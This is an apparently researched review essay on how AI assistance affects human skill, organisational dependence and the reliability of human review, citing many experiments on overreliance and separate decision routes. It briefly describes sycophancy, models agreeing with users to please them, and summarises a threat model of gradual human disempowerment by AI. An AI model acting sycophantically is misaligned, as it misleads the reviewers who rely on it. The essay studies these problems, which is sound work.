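Someone who has never done a task unaided has no skill to lose, but they may learn less if an AI helps them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 52 programmers to write two short programs with or without an AI assistant, using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

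Afterwards, all of them took a quiz on the library without using AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group had not worked significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the task, compared with one for those with AI, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The result is awkward for organisations that plan to have people check AI-written code, because those people will need debugging skills.

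Among participants who used the assistant, learning varied with how they used it. Twelve let it write the code or repeatedly asked it to fix problems, and the average scores for these ways of working ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, with averages from 65 to 86 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable.

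The experiment lasted about an hour and tested what participants knew immediately afterwards. The researchers paid them a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn the library. People who needed it for their jobs might have taken more care. But the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that do the whole task.

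Longer-term data on programmers point the same way but are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. Users linked to the team rosters of two elite competitions were an exception, perhaps because people qualify for these only if they have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Users chose for themselves whether to use AI, so some may have turned to it because their progress had already slowed.

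Trainee doctors show signs of the opposite effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI got better results. Six people are too few to settle much. A colonoscopy system only marks a spot on the screen, and the trainee still has to steer the camera and decide what the spot is. A coding assistant can do the entire exercise, which may be why people learn less when they use one.

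### Staffing, deadlines and suppliers

An organisation can become dependent on AI even if its staff keep their skills, because it may no longer have enough staff to work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. A screening service with such results would have good reason to employ fewer readers. If it cut their number in proportion to the work, returning to the old method would require about 1.8 times as many readers as it had left. This example is hypothetical, because the trial measured workload, not job cuts.

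Deadlines can also turn reliance into dependence. If automatic approvals let the companies in the Medicare pilot handle twice as many requests with the same clinicians, doctors will start to schedule treatment around the usual three-day wait for an answer. The clinicians could then no longer meet that deadline without the software, however good their judgment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives economic reasons to expect reliance to become dependence. Firms that keep close human oversight may lose business to competitors that don't. Firms and workers also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". A hospital that expects software to read most scans in ten years might train fewer radiologists today. If the software then arrives late or disappoints, the hospital will be short of radiologists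 and have more reason to use whatever software is available.

Many organisations may also come to depend on the same few suppliers. A supplier can copy its software for the cost of the computing, whereas every new human expert needs years of training, so large suppliers have an advantage. A hospital that loses its specialists can send scans to a neighbouring hospital. But if both have replaced their specialists with the same product, an outage, a faulty update or a steep price rise affects both at once, and neither can help the other. Buying from different suppliers only partly protects them, because separate AI models can make the same mistakes. Regulators or large buyers could keep more suppliers in business, but a single hospital has little influence over that.

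### Losing the basis for comparison

To know what an AI system adds, an organisation has to know how well its people would do without it. Once everyone uses the system, the only results from unaided work are old ones, from different cases and often different staff.

Unaided results collected after people start using AI can also mislead, if the AI has already changed how they work. In the three months after the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent without it, so it seemed to add about 3 percentage points. But detection with AI was about 3 points lower than the 28.4 per cent recorded before the centres introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it. That depends on whether the fall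 in unaided detection in their own study was real.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular tests with the AI switched off. They define a drift rate for unaided performance Q between two tests at times t₁ and t₂:

drift = (Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

A negative drift rate means that people's performance without the AI is getting worse. Di Santi and Florida want organisations to improve the joint performance of people and AI only as long as the rate does not fall below zero. They have tested this in a computer simulation but not on people. Zero is too low a threshold for newcomers. A trainee who would normally improve by 10 points in a year but improves by only 2 has a positive drift rate, yet has lost most of a year's learning. To detect that loss, an organisation would need to compare her with trainees who learned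 without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data cover huge numbers of people but show only how they apply skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning but are small. The paper concludes only that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### From organisations to society

Kulveit and colleagues argue that steps like these could add up until people in general have lost control over the economy, culture and the state. They say these systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human work. That need gives those in charge a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. A state would have much less reason to attend to its citizens' needs if its taxes came from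 AI companies instead of its citizens' labour.

If AI replaces human work, both forms of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can use AI instead. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in others, for example when companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence regulation and public opinion. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each replacement may look sensible to the people who choose it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction.

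Disempowerment goes well beyond organisational dependence. A hospital that cannot read scans without AI still answers to its patients, its funders and the courts, which can make it change course. Disempowerment would require those outside controls to fail too, so the studies of colonoscopy and programming provide very little evidence about whether it will happen.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because people keep their bargaining power as long as employers and governments need them for something important. Progress has shown little sign of stopping so far, but laws, costs or public resistance could slow AI's spread through the economy.

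### The calculator reply

Losing a skill may not matter if a better tool is always available. Hardly anyone minds that few people can still work out a square root on paper. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

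A simple calculation shows what the reply depends on. Let *a* be performance with the AI, *h₀* people's unaided performance before it arrived, *h₁* their unaided performance after losing practice, and *q* the share of cases in which the AI is unavailable. If *a* is higher than *h₁*, the organisation does better on average with the AI, despite the skill loss, when

q < (a − h₀) / (a − h₁)

Suppose that the Polish fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent was entirely due to skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If it did the same for these doctors, their detection rate with AI, *a*, would be 36.5 per cent, and they would find more adenomas than before they adopted it as long as it was available in at least 43 per cent of examinations. At their actual rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, they would have found more adenomas if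 they had never adopted it. So the size of the actual benefit matters at least as much as the size of the skill loss.

The formula treats all cases as equally important and assumes that people know when the AI has failed. Calculators nearly meet these conditions. They are almost never wrong, a broken one is usually easy to spot, and another brand will give the same answer. An AI system can be wrong while appearing to work normally, and if Bainbridge is right, the cases it leaves to people will be harder than average.

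Losing a skill matters more when people need it to supervise the tool. Someone who has forgotten long division can still decide which numbers to divide on a calculator. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from a calculator because it can increasingly take over this judgment too. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the skill that suffered most was the one people would use to find the AI's mistakes.

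Some losses are easier to reverse than others. If experienced doctors merely pay less attention on days without AI, which would be consistent with both the Polish and Norwegian results, they may recover soon after a hospital removes the AI. A workforce that learned the job with AI from the start may have no earlier skill to recover, and the people who could have taught it may have retired by then.

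## The view that better-designed assistance makes human review reliable

Many researchers who study how people use AI treat overreliance as a design fault that better software and working conditions could correct. Passi and Vorvoreanu say that helping users develop appropriate reliance is an important goal of system design, because policymakers who ask for human oversight make those users the last line of defence. On this view, one decision-maker is enough for an organisation, provided that her software helps her notice its errors.

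The view has economic appeal. If a clinician in the Medicare pilot needs ten minutes to read a file, a separate reading of 100 files takes almost 17 hours, and the time grows with every file added. Most of the cost of a better screen, by contrast, comes once. A single decider can also combine her own knowledge with the software's findings, whereas someone has to settle disagreements between two separate routes.

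There is also evidence that people can, to some extent, tell good advice from bad, which gives designers an ability to build on. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. Those who saw ordinary answers, with no special help, accepted about 82 per cent of the right ones and about half of the wrong ones.

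Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check by weighing effort against reward. If so, designers can reduce overreliance by making checks easier or accuracy more rewarding. In the earlier Medicare example, if software showed the clinician where to look and cut each check from ten minutes to two, she would spend less than seven hours per corrected error instead of more than 33.

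### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing interrupts people so that they have to think before they accept an answer. Doctors used it before AI, for example in checklists and in pauses to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

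When the AI named the wrong ingredient, participants with immediate explanations followed it 64 per cent of the time and picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With forcing, participants followed it 48 per cent of the time and picked the right one 27 per cent of the time. People without AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

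Over all questions, though, forcing made almost no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent on questions where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the gain on questions where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would reduce average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79 per cent of the time. That threshold is rough because it rests on small differences, but it suggests that forcing suits mediocre systems, or decisions where accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice.

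Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On the whole task, including the choice of substitute, forcing clearly improved performance in those cases only among people with a high need for cognition.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced predictions of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered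 what would happen if a step changed, and some did both.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the people who answered them did significantly better only than those who answered the "what if" questions, and not significantly better than those who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the questions about assumptions than with none (odds ratio 0.45). These results don't seem to support the method.

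Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is the version that brings a review step closest to a separate route. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it with 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI described to them as 96 per cent accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90 per cent on the first ten recordings, then 60, then 50, and zero on the last ten. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the advice.

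Accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent on the first ten recordings to 58 per cent on the last ten. On those last ten, the physicians who decided before seeing the advice gave the right final answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so many of these physicians must have given up a right answer after seeing a wrong one. Their self-confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had got worse.

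Few real systems would fail so completely or so fast. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, which may have confused people. Still, the experiment undermines the hope that people will defend an answer once they have committed to it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have another benefit, which is preserving diagnostic skill. A hospital that stored the first answers could also look for a sudden rise in disagreements with the AI, which individual physicians might not notice.

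### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea that an explanation helps a reviewer find the flaw in an AI's reasoning. It used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

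Vasconcelos and colleagues thought such experiments had failed because checking the explanation took as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, they asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with the help of an AI's suggestion. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. Highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A written list of turns ("left, left, up") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because it was so tedious to follow.

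Few errors are as easy to see as a path that goes through a wall. Some claims about a patient's file are nearly as easy to check. If the software recommends approval because the notes record six weeks of physiotherapy, it can show the clinician the entry. If it recommends refusal because the notes contain no record of physiotherapy, it has no passage to show, and the clinician has to search the whole file. So explanations may help least with refusals for missing evidence, which are the decisions that CMS wants a clinician to review.

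Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared several ways of helping people check an AI's work. They asked 162 people to verify details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation written by a language model. The middle two columns below are calculated from the group averages.

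| What people could consult | Time per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | about 91% | about 74% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 84% | about 81% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 98% | about 41% | 81% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with the AI explanation missed about three in five errors. They worked fastest and trusted the AI most. The paragraphs saved time without leading people to miss as many errors, although people who had only paragraphs rejected more right answers. For lists and summaries, which draw on a whole article, the full text worked better than the explanation.

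Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 82 per cent of the time, the explanation group would have the highest average accuracy of the three groups while still missing most of the AI's errors. Part of the effect may come from the instructions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had prompted that AI to justify the answer. Participants who took it for a real second opinion had a reason to defer to it.

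Links to outside sources have worked better than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. They agreed with its wrong answers 78 per cent of the time when it gave only an answer, 83 per cent when it added an explanation and 68 per cent when it added links instead. Links also raised agreement with right answers, from 67 to 73 per cent. People spent about half a minute longer on a wrong answer with links than on one without.

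That is an improvement in both directions, but people still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers. Participants opened a link in only about 28 per cent of cases, and when the model gave both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers rose back to 77 per cent. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. Similarly, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up a right answer when they thought a source backed the AI's wrong one.

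A model can also argue against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people answers to science problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

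Their figures give weaker support. Participants judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly with either two-sided arguments or the model's full reasoning, 58.3 per cent with one-sided arguments and 53.8 per cent with no explanation. Of the answers that participants accepted, 40.9 per cent were wrong with two-sided arguments, the lowest share in any group, but the share was almost as low with the model's full reasoning, at 41.9 per cent. With 25 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

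*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by its "error verifiability", or whether it helps people tell if the answer is correct. According to the paper, a model has to bring in suitable outside information to improve on this measure. This is consistent with the better results for links and retrieved paragraphs. A reviewer can check an answer against a patient's notes, but an explanation from the model that gave the answer may just repeat the same mistake.

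### Displayed confidence

Displaying a model's confidence could let reviewers save their effort for the doubtful cases. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three such displays on their medical questions: a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step in the argument, and red shading on the words the model had been least likely to choose. None improved accuracy, which was 66 per cent without a display and between 62 and 65 per cent with one.

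The displays did change people's behaviour. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent. With the diagram, people opened a link on 32 per cent of questions, down from 56 per cent, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. This would be sensible if the scores were reliable, but language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the displays developers can easily build now than about what a well-calibrated display could achieve.

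In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared highlighting with two other methods. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate how many beans were in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The advice came unaltered, carried a warning to check it, had its uncertain words highlighted, or contained an argument without the answer. The table shows the results for the logic questions, using the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.

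| Form of advice | Relative AI reliance (wrong answers corrected when the AI was right) | Relative self-reliance (right answers kept when the AI was wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Warning to check | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Answer left unstated | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both helped people keep right answers, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the warning significantly improved the balance between keeping right answers and accepting good advice, and no method did so for the jars. People took much longer when the answer was left out, and those who saw highlighting gave the AI lower ratings.

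None of the methods significantly changed how many logic questions people got right. Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 36 per cent before the advice to 46 per cent after it. It would have reached 62 per cent if participants had always ended up with the right answer when either they or the AI had it. Supporters of better design hope for that full 26-point gain, but participants in this experiment achieved less than half of it.

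### Training, planted errors and rewards

Training can prepare reviewers for systematic errors, such as those that Rosbach and colleagues' pathology model made on images from unfamiliar sources. A laboratory could tell its pathologists which slides to be suspicious of, and test whether they are.

General warnings are easier to give but seem to achieve less. Skitka's students and the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed wrong advice even though they had been prepared for it, but neither experiment shows how they would have done without that preparation. The EU's AI Act nevertheless relies partly on making reviewers aware of automation bias. Information about a system's record can even do harm after conditions change. Schlicker and colleagues think the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

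An organisation can also plant errors in the AI's advice to see whether the reviewer notices them, which Hunter and colleagues call a reliance drill. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check. Drills measure how often reviewers catch errors, which ordinary agreement rates do not, and they may keep reviewers alert by exposing them to errors more often.

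Suppose that the Medicare software is wrong in one file in 100 and the company plants errors in four more in every 100. The clinician now meets an error once in 20 files, so searching for one no longer feels pointless. But four-fifths of the errors she catches are artificial, and the company must remove the ones she misses before a patient gets the wrong decision. Measuring her detection rate also takes many planted errors. If she catches ten of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. And if the planted errors look different from real ones, she may learn to spot only the planted ones. Hunter and colleagues argue for drills but do not report an experiment on whether drills reduce overreliance.

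Rewards for accuracy give reviewers a greater stake in the decision. In an experiment with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell as payment for accuracy rose, and small payments also reduced it somewhat in a study by Marcoccia and colleagues. Accountability can have a similar effect. In a 2000 follow-up to the flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

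Experimenters can pay for accuracy because they know the right answers. Employers often don't know them, or learn them only when someone challenges a decision. In the Medicare pilot, the company loses its payment for a wrong refusal only if the patient appeals and wins. To reward clinicians for accuracy, someone would have to carefully decide a sample of cases, including uncontested ones, without knowing what the software recommended.

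### How the AI model answers

Designers can also change how confidently the model's answers are worded. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer in 4 per cent of cases when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent when it began "I am certain it's". Such wording helps people only if the answers that sound unsure are the ones likely to be wrong.

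Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, found that when a system expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more right answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Some overreliance remained. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, for impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…". Microsoft now recommends first-person hedging to developers, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

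*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, and that systems trained on such ratings tend to favour certainty. The same kind of training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. Sycophancy would especially undermine procedures in which reviewers decide before consulting the model. If a clinician tells the model that she intends to refuse a request and it agrees because she said so, its agreement makes her more confident without giving her any new evidence.

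Developers address some of this in their published rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character the company wants its Claude models to have, says Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. The test is whether the person would, on reflection, approve of the reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently to someone who has said they want to improve. Anthropic also accepts that people may trust an AI they cannot check, much as they trust a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, if the AI is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability.

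OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, also forbids sycophancy. Its late-2025 version ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This gives a model a reason to decline when it doesn't know. The two documents describe what the companies intend, so a hospital would still have to test whether a given model behaves that way on the hospital's own cases.

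One useful test is how often a model guesses. An organisation can count the model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

This rate matters to a reviewer. In an invented example, two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses on 60 per cent of the rest, so it gives 84 answers, of which about 29 per cent are wrong. The second guesses on 5 per cent of the rest, so it gives 62 answers, of which about 3 per cent are wrong. It leaves the other 38 questions to people, who start on them without seeing a wrong answer first.

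A low guessing rate does not mean that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. When only 3 per cent of answers are wrong, the reviewer also has even less reason to check them, so she may miss most of the errors that remain. An organisation that chooses a cautious model needs enough people who can handle the questions the model declines.

### Modest gains, habit and speed

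Experiments on methods to improve reliance have produced no consistent benefit. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments, seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and combines very different methods, so it doesn't show that better design can't help. But the mixed results make it risky for an organisation to assume that a method that worked elsewhere will work with its own staff.

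Supporters can reply that many of these experiments were unfair tests. Researchers often recruited members of the public, gave them unfamiliar questions and made half of the AI's answers wrong. Professionals who know the subject and will face the consequences may check more carefully. In the trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, only one in ten of the AI's wrong predictions misled the specialists. But the physicians who listened to heart sounds were also working in their own field, and they did badly. Professional knowledge seems to help most when the evidence is clear enough for the reviewer to see that the AI is wrong.

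The objection that reviewers will get used to the assistance is harder to answer, because most of the experiments were so short. Participants took about ten minutes in Bo and colleagues' study, 15 in Buçinca and colleagues' and an hour in Ghosh and colleagues'. A clinician might answer a question about her assumptions thoughtfully on the first day and click through it by the end of the month. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians start to ignore frequent warnings. The static warning did best in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but the major chatbots already display similar warnings, and people still accept wrong answers from them. Only a study that follows the same reviewers for months could show how much of an initial gain lasts.

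Most of these methods also use up time that the AI was meant to save. A 30-second wait on each of 200 requests adds 100 minutes to a clinician's day. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who had the full article took almost twice as long as those with an AI explanation. An organisation can accept the delay for a few serious decisions, such as refusals of treatment, and let easy approvals through. But it must then know in advance which cases are easy, and it often relies on the same software to sort them.

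The companies that sell AI systems may also have little commercial reason to adopt the methods that work. Bo and colleagues' participants rated the unaltered advice highest, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants were more likely to catch errors with designs they liked less. A developer that chooses designs by user satisfaction or repeat use will tend to drop the ones that make people check. A hospital or public agency could require those designs when it buys the software, but it would be asking for a slower and less popular product, usually after justifying the purchase on the grounds that it would save time.

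## The view that a separate route must be able to decide without the AI

Safety engineers usually assume that any part of a system will sometimes fail, and design the rest to cope. If people tend to follow an answer on a screen, these engineers would rather hide the answer from one of the deciders than train her to resist it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They want designers to trust the AI as little as possible and guard against its failures with simpler parts that engineers can verify. They consider human review a weak safeguard because of automation bias.

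In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". They think efforts to make a model trustworthy provide little credible assurance, because nobody knows exactly how it works. On this view, an organisation should treat the model as untrusted and check it from outside with something that fails in different ways. For office decisions, that check could be a person who reaches her own answer from the file.

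### A thousand cases

Suppose an organisation must decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI gets 40 wrong, and a person working without it gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer sees the AI's answers and accepts 70 per cent of its errors, 28 of those errors remain.

Now suppose that the person never sees the AI's answers and that her errors are independent of the AI's. She will also be wrong in only 10 per cent of the 40 cases that the AI gets wrong, which is 4 cases. Only the AI is wrong in another 36 cases and only she is wrong in 96, so they disagree on 132. Someone has to settle these disagreements, and the number of errors that remain depends heavily on how well they do it.

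| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 0 |
| Person alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer who accepts 70% of the AI's errors | 28 | 1,000 |
| Separate person, with disputes settled by a second person who is wrong in 10% of them | about 17 | 1,132 |
| Separate person, with disputes settled in the AI's favour | 40 | 1,000 |
| Separate person, with disputes settled by tossing a coin | 70 | 1,000 |

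In general, let *a* be the AI's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that a reviewer accepts and *g* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Then

error rate with review = a × r + (1 − a) × g

The total of 28 errors in the example is correct only if *g* is zero. If the reviewer also changed 12 of the AI's 960 right answers to wrong ones, the total would be 40, no better than the AI alone.

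Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used an equation of this form to study software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. In their invented but realistic example, the people reading the mammograms miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers, which are 90 per cent of the total, lowers that figure only to 18.7 per cent. Readers miss 14 per cent of easy cancers even when the software marks them, so better software alone cannot reduce the miss rate for easy cancers below 14 per cent.

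For a separate route, let *h* be the person's unaided error rate and *e* the error rate of whoever settles the disputes. If the two routes err independently,

undetected errors = a × h

disputes = a + h − 2 × a × h

final error rate = undetected errors + disputes × e

Correlated errors would leave more than 4 mistakes undetected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses layers of defence against attacks on AI systems, extends the first formula to any number of layers by multiplying their miss rates. It warns that the product needs correcting if the layers are not independent.

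Independence reduces only the number of unnoticed errors. An organisation that stores the person's answers but acts on the AI's still makes 40 wrong decisions. To do better than the reviewer in the example, whoever settles the disputes must get fewer than about 18 per cent of them wrong. This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because disputed cases are probably harder than average.

The person who settles disputes can also over-rely on the AI. If she knows which answer is the AI's and accepts it in 70 per cent of the 36 disputes where it is wrong, about 25 errors get through. The 4 undetected errors bring the total to 29, so the organisation has paid for a separate route that does no better than a reviewer. She should therefore decide without knowing which answer came from the AI, and preferably before seeing either answer.

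Errors are hardest to detect when the answer is yes or no, because two wrong answers always match. If the answer is a diagnosis or a sum of money, two deciders can be wrong in different ways, and the mismatch shows that at least one of them is mistaken.

### Four medical studies

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements in four medical studies. Radiologists classified knee scans, a group of students and professionals at a university hospital classified heart tracings (ECGs), orthopaedists looked for fractures on spinal X-rays, and endoscopy specialists and trainees assessed short videos.

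In one arrangement, participants saw the AI's answer from the start. In another, they followed the decide-first procedure. In a third, which Cabitza and colleagues call displacement, the first person never saw the AI's answer, and a second person's judgment was final if the first person and the AI disagreed. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | AI visible from the start | Person decides first, then revises | Displacement |
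|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans (14 participants) | 76 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 87 |
| ECGs (44) | 54 | 70 | 82 | 66 | 63 |
| Spinal X-rays (16) | 79 | 78 | not tested | 88 | 89 |
| Endoscopy (256) | 77 | 82 | not tested | 80 | 85 |

Displacement had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, although its lead over deciding first was not significant for the X-rays. This is weaker support for separate routes than it seems, because only the knee and ECG studies included an ordinary review step. Displacement was 3 points more accurate than ordinary review in one and 19 points less accurate in the other. In both studies, showing the AI's answer from the start also led to higher accuracy than deciding first.

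Cabitza and colleagues only simulated the displacement arrangement, drawing the second answers at random from those that participants had given before seeing the AI's. The second answers therefore reflect the real difficulty of the disputed cases. But someone who knows that a case is in dispute may take more care over it, or may guess that the first person was wrong.

The poor ECG result is easier to understand from the formulas. If errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, displacement beats the AI alone only when

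(1 − a) / a < ((1 − h) / h)²

The left side is the AI's odds of being right, and the right side is the square of a person's odds. Displacement changes the AI's answer only when two people both reject it, so it helps only if their combined judgment is more reliable than the AI's. In the ECG study, people's odds were about 1.2 to 1, or 1.4 when squared, and the AI's were 2.3 to 1. For the knee scans, people's squared odds were about 10 and the AI's odds were about 4. In the 1,000-case example, these figures are 81 and 24, and the two people would help unless the AI was right in almost 99 per cent of cases.

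By the same arithmetic, even a mediocre AI can be useful in a separate route. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that if people are right 85 per cent of the time, adding an AI that is right only about 70 per cent of the time would raise accuracy to 90 per cent. The AI would help mainly by picking out the cases that need a second human opinion.

### Choices in building a separate route

Who decides first matters a great deal only if one decider sees the other's answer, so the software should record the person's decision before showing her the AI's. It should also keep that decision if she later changes her mind, since people may abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice, as happened in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment.

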